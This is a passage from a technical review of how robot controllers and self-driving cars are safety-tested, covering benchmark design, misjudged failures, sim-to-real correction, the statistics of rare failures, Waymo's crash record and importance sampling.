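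*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes a larger test on cheap robot arms, with seven controllers, 12 tasks and about 30 runs of each combination. The team released the weights for every combination of controller and task, the software containers, and recordings of all 2,518 runs. Another laboratory can therefore run the same software, but cannot recreate the physical test. The operators did not record where they placed the objects or use a fixed time limit. Some objects wore out during the tests, and one camera was misaligned for six of the seven controllers. All tests of a given task took place at a single robot station, so the team does not know whether a second, nominally identical station would give the same success rates.

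Alternatively, a benchmark can let conditions vary between comparisons and match them only within each comparison. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks and scenes. For each task, an evaluator ran two controllers one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which, and recorded a preference. A statistical model combined 612 such comparisons into a ranking of seven controllers.

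To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five controllers on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The paired comparisons gave a ranking closer to the one from all the runs than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But this check favours the paired method, because both the paired and full rankings used the same tasks and scenes, and two-sevenths of the runs counted towards both.

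A buyer also cannot tell from a ranking whether even the best controller is safe enough. That would require two laboratories to test the same controller on the same task and compare their failure rates, which none of these three projects did.

### Overfitting to a public test

Researchers keep the settings that score well on a public benchmark, so scores can rise without any improvement in the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure. This is called overfitting, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. Safety Gym offers some protection because its simulator draws a new layout for every episode, which prevents a controller from passing by memorising a route. But Ray and colleagues did not set aside separate layouts for testing, so developers can tune and test their controllers on layouts from the same source.

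A fixed public list of layouts is riskier because a vendor who knows the 256 test seeds can train a controller on exactly those layouts. A perfect score would then be weak evidence of how the controller behaves on other layouts. The seeds must be public for anyone to replay the test, but the test is fair only if the vendor did not know them beforehand.

In simulation, a test can be replayable without letting the vendor tune the controller to it in advance. The vendor first freezes the controller and publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the file that almost certainly changes if the file does. The tester then draws new random seeds, runs the test, and publishes the seeds with the results. Anyone with access to the controller can replay the test, and the next vendor gets different seeds.

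Where new test cases are expensive, an organiser can keep a fixed set hidden. Outsiders then cannot check the cases for errors. Each published score also gives developers a little information about the cases, so the organiser needs to limit how often each vendor may submit a controller.

RoboArena's evaluators make up new tasks as they go, so developers have no fixed list to train on. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that developers can over-optimise for crowd-sourced tests too, though they think this is less likely while robot controllers are still limited. Atreya and colleagues have not tested how well RoboArena withstands evaluators who deliberately give false ratings.

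New test layouts protect against memorising old ones, but if the same rule generates the training and test layouts, a controller can still depend on features they share. For example, a robot tuned for eight circular hazards on a flat square area could pass thousands of new layouts of that kind and still drive into a square hazard.

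## When does a benchmark result hold in real use?

A controller can pass thousands of simulated episodes and still be unsafe on a customer's machine. The result carries over only if four conditions hold:

- The failure event captures the harm that matters.
- The test records failures correctly.
- The test conditions resemble those of real use.
- The system in use is the one that the tester ran.

Running more episodes narrows the confidence bound, but it does not repair a breach of any of these conditions.

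### Finishing the task unsafely

Many benchmarks for robot arms count a run as a success if the right object ends up in the right place. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm this criterion can miss. Its 97 simulated tasks each have a hazard and at least one safe way to finish. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can that is propping up a bottle. If the robot moves the can straight away, the bottle falls, but a conventional test would still count the run as a success because the can reaches its plate.

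In 27 of the tasks, the danger is present at the start, as with the propped bottle. Another 40 test how the robot moves, for example whether it carries a dumbbell too close to a pair of glasses. The remaining 30 test whether it leaves a hazard behind, such as a bottle too near the edge of a shelf. The simulator keeps running for five seconds after the robot reaches its goal, in case something slides or falls.

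The researchers tested four large robot models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Each model attempted each task 30 times, for a total of 11,640 runs. The robots finished the task in 33.7 per cent of runs but finished it safely in only 9.8 per cent. A conventional test would have counted every finished run as a success, although 71 per cent of them broke the task's safety requirement.

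Every task contains a direct but unsafe way to finish, so the 71 per cent figure is not a forecast for an ordinary kitchen. To predict harm at a particular site, a buyer would also need to know how often such hazards occur there.

Telling the robots in general terms to work safely barely raised their rate of safe completion, from 9.8 to 10.1 per cent. Describing the specific hazard lowered the rate to 5.9 per cent, because the robots finished fewer tasks and 73 per cent of the finished runs were still unsafe.

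### Turning a rule into a failure event

A regulator's rule often starts as a sentence such as "stay on the track", which leaves open how long a car may be off it. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, translate such rules into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that unfold over time. It combines simple comparisons with terms such as "always", "until" and "within 60 steps". For a car in the video game Mario Kart, their track rule is:

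always (if the car is off the track, it is back on the track within 60 steps).

A count of unsafe steps cannot express this rule. A car that leaves the track once for 61 steps has the same count as one that leaves it 61 times for one step each time, but only the first car breaks the rule.

Translating a rule into a formula can also leave loopholes. A car that repeatedly spends 60 steps on the grass and then one on the track always complies, although it is off the track 98 per cent of the time. The team's rule against sharp turns for a small wheeled robot avoids this problem by requiring the robot to return to gentle steering within 50 steps of a sharp turn and keep it up for at least five. Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that people may translate the same rule differently, so a regulator should try a formula on examples of acceptable and unacceptable driving before using it.

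Every run receives a robustness score, which measures how far it was from breaking the rule. With a speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour, the score is 90 minus the car's top speed. A car that peaks at 85 scores 5, and one that peaks at 102 scores −12. A negative score means the run broke the rule, so a tester can count such runs as failures and calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound. The size of the score also indicates severity, but only within one rule, because different rules use different units.

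In the experiments, developers used the scores to change the reward and retrain the controllers. The share of runs that complied with the track rule rose from 8 to 99 per cent, though the worst remaining violation was as severe as before. Across six rules for the car and the wheeled robot, compliance rose by an average of 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues give 43.8, apparently because they record one rise, from 9 to 36 per cent, as 53 points. All the racing runs used the same track under the same conditions, so they provide little evidence about other tracks. The method needs only recordings of the robot's behaviour, so a regulator with black-box access could use it. However, the method does not search for rare failures.

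### Recording failures correctly

A well-chosen failure event is no use if the test misjudges whether it happened. If p is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures that the judge catches and f is the share of successes that it wrongly records as failures, the measured failure rate m is

m = s × p + f × (1 − p).

When failures are rare, false alarms can make up most of the measured failure rate. SafeStage's automatic judge uses the simulator's exact record of positions and contacts, and Luo and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 240 videos. Their percentages imply that it flagged 160 of the 162 runs that people judged unsafe and 7 of the 78 they judged safe. Those false alarms matter little for robots that break the requirement in 70 per cent of runs. But with the same error rates, a controller that broke it in 1 per cent of runs would appear to do so in about 10 per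 cent. Some of the seven may have been real violations, since a brief contact is hard to see on video.

A real robot has no simulator to report exact positions, so testers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The best of the 13 that Navasardyan and colleagues tested in FailBench had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. That figure alone does not determine how wrong a measured failure rate will be. Here are two hypothetical judges with the same balanced accuracy, for a robot that fails in 5 per cent of runs:

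| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 70% | 56% |
| Successes recognised | 84% | 98% |
| Measured failure rate | 18.7% | 4.7% |

Judge A makes the robot look nearly four times as dangerous as it is. Judge B gives almost the right rate by luck, because its false alarms roughly offset the 44 per cent of failures it misses. Judge B would therefore be a poor guide to which runs failed.

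The errors in FailBench are often the dangerous kind, in which a model reports success after the robot has failed. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma-4-31B described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. More reasoning did not solve the problem. The model's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested five models trained specifically to detect robot failures, and all five scored lower than the general models they started from, two of them only slightly. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6 per cent, but about 80 per cent of the runs in that test were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labelled 58 of the 60 runs as failures.

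Cropping the images to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised the best model's balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. It corrected 223 judgements and spoiled 160. A tester can also measure the judge's errors by checking a random sample of runs by hand, and then solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (m − f)/(s − f).

For Judge A this gives (0.187 − 0.16)/(0.70 − 0.16), which is 5 per cent. The correction also magnifies any sampling error in the measured rate, here by a factor of 1.9, and errors in s and f add to it. The hand-checked runs must come from the same robot and task, because the best model's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across FailBench's sources. For a test of a few hundred runs, checking them all by hand may be simpler.

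### From the simulator to the machine

Even a perfect record of a simulated test describes only the simulated machine. Simulators approximate friction, contact between objects, airflow, lighting and the delay in a motor's response. Even small differences can matter in a closed loop, as CORE-RL's tests with sensor noise showed.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, certified controllers in simulation and then ran them on real hardware. They extended SMC-ES, which alternates between training a controller and testing it on random new scenarios. Their program begins with a small region of starting states where a conventional controller is provably safe under a simplified model. Whenever the learned controller passes a test, the program enlarges the region and trains and tests again. Passing means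 that, with 99 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of simulated scenarios lead to a safety violation or a reward below a set level.

They applied this to a cart that balances a pole, where the final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one, and to a four-rotor drone, where it was 224 times as large. The difference mostly reflects the number of variables that describe each machine, four for the cart and twelve for the drone. In both cases, the region grew by an average of about 57 per cent along each dimension.

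The final controllers worked on the real cart and drone, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. But the simulated results did not predict which controller would do better. The team trained one version with noise in its observations and commands and another without. In simulation, both passed the test for the cart, and the one trained without noise had a slightly higher guaranteed reward. On the real cart without the fan, the version trained with noise settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, depending on the starting position, while the other took 14 to 19 seconds.

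Some controllers from the first stage of training had the same kind of certificate, for the small initial region, but failed when the team moved them to a new setting. The version trained without noise failed to balance the pole. Neither first-stage drone controller could complete its course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer. Their comparison supports a weaker claim, because the final controllers had also had more training and the team did not run any unverified controllers on the hardware. There were also too few hardware runs to confirm a failure rate below 1 per cent.

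### Correcting simulated results with real trials

A tester who can afford some real trials can use them to measure the simulator's error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does this by recreating real scenes in simulation and running the controller in both. The simpler of its two estimators is

real failure rate ≈ failure rate in extra simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials,

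where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Suppose a tester runs 100 paired trials with these results:

| | Real robot fails | Real robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot fails | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated robot succeeds | 5 | 90 |

The real robot fails nine times and the simulated one five times, so the simulator understates the failure rate by four percentage points. If the simulated robot fails in 6 per cent of 1,000 extra scenes, the corrected estimate is 6 + 4 = 10 per cent.

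The real trials alone give an estimate of 9 per cent, with a typical error of 2.9 percentage points. The corrected estimate has a typical error of 2.5 points, about what 128 real trials would give without a simulator. The error is smaller because the paired real and simulated results agree. If the real and simulated failures had never coincided, the typical error would have been 3.8 points, which is worse than using the real trials alone.

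The researchers tried their method on a robot arm that picks up toy food and puts it down. Each run received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp, so the experiment measured skill, not safety. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that without simulation would have taken over a quarter more real trials. For a second controller, which the simulator modelled less accurately, the saving was just over 20 per cent. When the researchers restricted the same controller to three easier starting positions, simulated and real scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and the method gave no benefit.

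*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for delicate handling tasks. In both papers, the gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. A simulator with the right average failure rate can still be useless for this purpose if it predicts failures in the wrong scenes.

For a very safe controller, the method cannot replace many real trials. Suppose no real trial or simulated run fails. The real robot might still fail in rare scenes where the simulated one succeeds, and only real trials can reveal how common those scenes are. The upper bound on the real failure rate therefore cannot be lower than the one from the real trials alone. Extra simulations would not lower it unless the tester can justify an assumption about how far the simulator can be wrong.

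Such an assumption might limit how quickly the simulator's error can change with speed. Suppose a simulator's prediction of a robot's stopping distance is wrong by 2 centimetres at both 1 and 2 metres per second. If the error can change by at most 10 centimetres for each extra metre per second, it cannot exceed 7 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second. Without that limit, the error between the two measured speeds could be any size. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) uses limits of this kind and notes that measurements can show a limit is wrong but cannot confirm that it holds away from the tested points. The limit therefore has to come from another source, such as known physics.

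Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators to decide how much weight to give each real trial. Before each trial, they use simulated data to help predict whether the result will be above or below the average so far, and they give the trial more weight when the prediction is more confident. The simulators do not have to match reality as long as their predictions are informative. The weighted average is more accurate than an ordinary one only if the reduction in random error outweighs any bias from the weights. For instance, if runs that are likely to succeed tend to get more weight, the robot will look safer than it is. Even a more accurate estimate does not provide a guaranteed ceiling, and *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) considers how to add one.

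### Alarms also need the right conditions

When a test cannot cover all the conditions of use, an alarm might still stop the robot before it fails. One such alarm, SAFE, reads the internal activity of a robot model at each step and calculates a risk score. Engineers set the alarm's threshold using recordings of successful runs, so that only a chosen share of such runs, say 10 per cent, would set it off. This calibration holds only if later runs resemble the recordings. If poor lighting raises the scores of all runs, far more than 10 per cent of successful runs may trigger the alarm. A change that lowers the scores would make the alarm miss failures.

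In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on robots facing clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They compared it with their own version, which they trained and calibrated on extra runs where they deliberately changed the scene or the instruction. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings. An F1 score is high only if an alarm catches most failures and most of its warnings are correct.

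| Robot model | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in every case, which is good evidence that calibration data should include the changes a robot will meet. But on both real robots, SAFE scored lower than an alarm that predicts failure every time, and SAFECAST also scored lower than that alarm for π0. Such an alarm would be useless in practice, and its high score reflects how often these robots failed. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in arbitrary ways. A buyer should therefore test the alarm, like the controller, under the conditions of use. This kind of alarm also needs access to the model's internal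 activity, which a buyer with black-box access lacks.

### When is a new test due?

A controller needs a new test after any change to its weights, input scaling, safety filter or the time between commands, even if the vendor describes the update as minor. When the controller runs as a remote service, the vendor can replace it without the buyer noticing. To detect changes, the buyer can store a set of observations with the controller's original outputs, then periodically resend the observations and compare the results. If the controller has no randomness or internal memory, any difference reveals a change. Identical outputs suggest that the controller is unchanged but don't prove it, because an update may affect only its outputs for other observations.

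Frequent updates create extra work and a statistical problem. If each update has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and still passing its test, an unsafe one will probably get through eventually. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) starts with a controller that is already operating safely and tests each proposed replacement. It lowers the permitted chance of error with each test, so the total stays within a fixed limit however many updates there are.

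One way to do this is to allow the kth test an error of 0.1/(k(k + 1)). The first test is allowed 5 per cent, the second 1.7 per cent and the third 0.8 per cent, and the total never exceeds 10 per cent. To show a failure rate below 5 per cent, the first update needs 59 episodes without a failure, the tenth needs 137 and the hundredth needs 225. Lifelong protection therefore requires a few times more testing per update, which is practical in simulation but may be a burden on real hardware.

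The machine can change even if the controller does not. Brakes wear, lenses get dirty, and motors heat up, as they did in AutoEval's repeated tests. Because no fixed interval between tests suits every machine, it is better to decide when to retest from physical measurements, such as stopping distance, sensor noise or the delay between command and movement. If a robot's certificate is based on it stopping within 10 metres, and a regular brake test measures 12 metres, the robot has left its operating domain and needs a repair or a new test.

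A certificate may also stop applying when the robot's surroundings change. A warehouse may install shinier flooring, start handling glass bottles or let people walk where only robots used to go. If the original test included such conditions in realistic proportions, the certificate still applies. Otherwise, the operator needs new test episodes under the new conditions. If only the proportions have changed, the tester can instead reweight the separate failure rates for each condition, such as open and crowded layouts, to match the new proportions.

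Operators should also count failures in use, because they may not notice every change. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, the probability of ten or more failures in 100 independent runs would be about 2.8 per cent, so ten failures are a good reason to suspend the certificate and investigate. But an operator who checks the count every day will eventually see a high count by chance, so the alarm level has to allow for repeated checks. Waiting for failures is also a poor way to discover a problem if each one injures someone, so the physical measurements are more important for dangerous machines.

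### Does the score measure safety or skill?

More capable models tend to do better on most tests, so a rising safety score may reflect general progress rather than special attention to safety. SafeStage's results give this objection some support. The figures below come from the runs that included a general request to work safely. The violation rate covers all runs, finished or not.

| Robot model | Finished | Finished safely | Violation rate | Unsafe share of finished runs |
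|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 | 53% | 15% | 70% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 42% | 12% | 75% | 71% |
| DreamZero | 29% | 10% | 64% | 66% |
| GR00T | 10% | 3% | 66% | 73% |

The models rank in the same order by safe completion as by completion alone. Cosmos3 finished five times as many tasks as GR00T, but the unsafe share of finished runs was nearly the same. A developer who reported only the rise in safe completion from 3 to 15 per cent could present an increase in skill as an increase in safety.

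The violation rate has the opposite weakness, because a robot can avoid some violations by doing little of the task. GR00T had the lowest rate of unsafe final states, which Luo and colleagues suggest is partly because it rarely got as far as putting the object down. The share of finished runs that are unsafe is more informative, but a weak model may finish only the easier tasks, so a fair comparison should use tasks that both models can complete.

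A robot that avoids people because it steers well is still safer than one that hits them, so whether a low failure rate comes from skill or from safety training does not matter to a buyer. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know whether a training method improves safety, or who expects the next, more capable model to be safer without further work.

A controller can also be good at its task but unsafe. CORE-RL's plain PPO controllers, for example, finished the task in every Goal episode but exceeded the safety budget too often to pass. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes a robot's demonstrated capability from its reliability in use, where conditions vary and errors compound.

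## Can testing show that failures are extremely rare?

The failure threshold is 5 per cent per episode in CORE-RL and 1 per cent in SMC-ES. The usual limit for a civil airliner is far lower, at one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this limit is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

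Littlewood and Strigini argued that no feasible amount of testing can show that a complex program fails so rarely. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both papers are about conventional software, but their core argument uses only the program's record of failures, so it applies equally to a neural network.

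### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). As with the zero-failure formula for episodes, the test must be long enough that a controller exactly at the limit would survive it only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3/λ.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails no more than once per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on ten thousand machines running day and night. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 that also gives three billion hours, and 4.6 billion for 99 per cent confidence. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement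 at 95 per cent confidence to 4.7 billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini also show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without a failure, the observer should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to its running for another s hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion. Raising that chance to 50 per cent requires a billion failure-free hours. This is less than the three billion needed for 95 per cent confidence because a 50 per cent chance is a weaker claim.

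Daniels and Tudor object to treating software failures as random. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run correctly for about 35,000 hours and fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would not reveal the fault unless that hour fell on a leap day. Even three billion hours without a failure may therefore not be enough if they do not cover the right conditions.

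Simulation has partly weakened the argument. Running 1,000 copies of a simulator at once, each 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete three billion simulated hours in about four months. But the result would hold for the real machine only if the simulator included every cause of failure, even one that produces a failure only once in a billion hours, and checking that requires hours of operation on the real machine.

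### Debugging and backup versions

Extrapolating from a program's record of improvement as testers fix its faults gives little help in showing that failures are extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with data from a command and control system. The expected time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and fixes, and 1,054 after 130. That 3.6-fold improvement took nearly 12 times as much testing in total, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

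Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which fixing faults had reduced a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, 23 faults would have to be removed before the program reached the reliability that aviation needs, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. It would take 340,000 years for the last of those faults to cause a failure and be found.

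A fix can also introduce a new fault, which is a bigger problem for learned controllers. A programmer may change only three lines of code, but retraining a network can alter its response to situations unrelated to the failure.

Redundancy works well against worn-out hardware, since two parts seldom break in the same second. The software equivalent is to have several teams write different versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is roughly one failure per 100 million hours, even though each version fails often enough for any laboratory to measure its failure rate.

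The calculation is wrong if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. If the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

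Measuring how often versions fail together still requires a long test. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show none. Redundancy does help. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1997 analysis of the same experiment in which three voting versions were five to nine times as reliable as one. But nobody can assume an improvement of a thousand or a million times. Networks trained with different seeds on the same data are likely to have a similar problem, since a situation missing from the data is missing for all of them.

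Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design systems that do not need such reliable software. British guidance for nuclear plants, for example, assumed that a program for emergency shutdown fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Showing a rate that low takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is practical. The plant then needs separate protection to reach its overall target. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, instead regulates how companies develop and check software, and sets no failure rate for it.

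### How many miles are enough?

Cars have an easier target because they are usually compared with human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they do better.

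| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Failure rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20 per cent lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The distances in the last row give the cars an 80 per cent chance of passing. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to drive the shortest distance in the deaths column and about 500 years to drive the longest. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years.

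In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, a critic called Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that they were asking whether to allow cars onto the roads in large numbers. A company cannot use the record of 100,000 cars to decide whether to release them.

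Kalra and Paddock also ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) combine the mileage with earlier evidence, such as design checks, using a method meant to avoid optimistic bias. They find that this makes some claims feasible but not others. The conclusion can depend heavily on the earlier evidence. Suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, an engineer who began with even odds would be 89 per cent sure of the lower rate, while one who began by giving it a 10 per cent chance would be only 47 per cent sure.

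### What Waymo's miles support

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, the company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than comparable human drivers. Waymo's figures imply roughly these counts:

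| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 crashes | 183 crashes | 20% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 crashes | 3 crashes | 13% |

The upper bounds are at 95 per cent confidence and take the human rate as exact. For injuries, chance is therefore no longer a plausible explanation of the difference. The remaining doubt is whether the human rate is accurate. Waymo adjusts it for the districts where its cars drive and for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. These adjustments affect the estimated reduction, which is 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. Even so, the advantage would disappear only if the overall human rate were more than five times too high.

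An independent study also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers, though the advantage was smaller and the study counted a broader class of crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that outsiders can make such comparisons only for companies that publish their mileage.

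The record is still too short to compare its death rate reliably with that of human drivers. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, with no improvement.

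The excellent result for serious injuries does not show that Waymo's death rate is below the national rate. The serious-injury category includes every fatal crash, so its upper bound also applies to fatal crashes, but that bound is 2.9 per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate or more. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths. It points to simulations of past fatal crashes and to a design that avoids speeding and distraction, which are reasons to expect fewer deaths but do not measure the death rate.

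### Do pooled miles measure one model?

The 271.3 million miles also come from many versions of the software. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes firm conclusions difficult. Waymo responds that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that recent versions account for most of the driving.

An average pooled across versions can hide a bad release. Suppose ten versions each drove 27 million miles. If nine had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles and the newest had 1.3, the average would be 0.67, the rate Waymo reports. The newest version would still be much safer than human drivers, but more than twice as dangerous as the ones before it. The pooled figure doesn't test the model now on the road. It measures how well the company has developed and operated its cars over the years, which is useful to a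 city deciding whether to admit them.

For injuries, Waymo could test each version separately. If a version's true rate were 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a three-million-mile test would have a 98 per cent chance of showing that it is below the human rate of 3.77, and the fleet drives millions of miles a week. A test for serious injuries would need about 14 million miles without a single such crash, and a test for deaths would need the full 275 million, by which time the company would probably have changed the software again. So the case for pooling data across versions is strongest for the rarest and worst outcomes, where a change in the software also matters most.

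In November 2026, Waymo's cars had problems in conditions that the comparison leaves out. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

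The 82 per cent figure covers only surface streets, so these incidents do not contradict it. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would not have included them even if it had covered freeways. The incidents show how one fault can cause several failures at once, since cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. They also support the old warning about fixes, because similar incidents in May had led to a first pause and corrective measures, but according to the state the cars kept entering construction zones.

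### Importance sampling

Rare failures take a long time to measure because almost every test run is uneventful. In a simulator, a tester can use importance sampling, which means making dangerous conditions common and then correcting the result for their increased frequency.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one episode out of 1,000, and the controller under test crashes in 1 per cent of those episodes. Its true failure rate is then one in 100,000, though the tester does not know this. In 10,000 ordinary episodes, there would probably be no crash at all. Importance sampling proceeds as follows:

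1. The tester writes down how often each condition occurs in real use. Here, hard braking has a probability of 0.001.
2. The tester chooses new probabilities for the test, such as 0.5 for hard braking.
3. The simulator runs 10,000 episodes with the new probabilities. About 5,000 include hard braking, and about 50 of those end in a crash.
4. Each crash gets a weight, which is the real probability of its condition divided by the test probability. For hard braking, this is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
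5. The tester adds up the weights and divides by the number of episodes: 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

With F = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, p for the real probability of an episode's conditions and q for the test probability, the general formula is

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ F × p/q, summed over all N episodes.

The typical error in the example is 14 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about five million episodes, 500 times as many, to reach the same precision. The estimate is correct on average as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

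An estimate that is correct on average can still mislead if the tester has overlooked a cause of crashes. Suppose that a plastic sheet blows across the road in one episode out of 10,000, and the controller crashes in half of those episodes. Sheets then cause five crashes in 100,000 episodes, out of a true total of six. The tester made hard braking common but left sheets as rare as before, relative to other ordinary conditions. There is a 78 per cent chance that the tester's 10,000 episodes include no sheet crash. The tester then reports a rate of one in 100,000, give or take 14 per cent, when the true rate is six times as high. In most of the other cases, one sheet crash occurs with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to 21 in 100,000. If the simulator contains no plastic sheets, the estimate is always too low.

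The margin of error can be small even when testing has missed some kinds of failure, because it reflects only the crashes that occurred. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes this danger for learned controllers and proposes calculating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a best estimate. The method learns which conditions cause failures and deliberately draws the boundary of that region too wide. This is safer, but still depends on assumptions about the region's shape.

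A tester can also report a separate bound for failures that nobody anticipated. In the example, the 5,000 episodes without hard braking produced no crash, so at 95 per cent confidence the failure rate in such episodes is below 6 in 10,000. That is sixty times the reported estimate. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 ordinary episodes without a crash. Importance sampling greatly reduces the amount of testing needed, but only for known dangers.

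### Searching for failures

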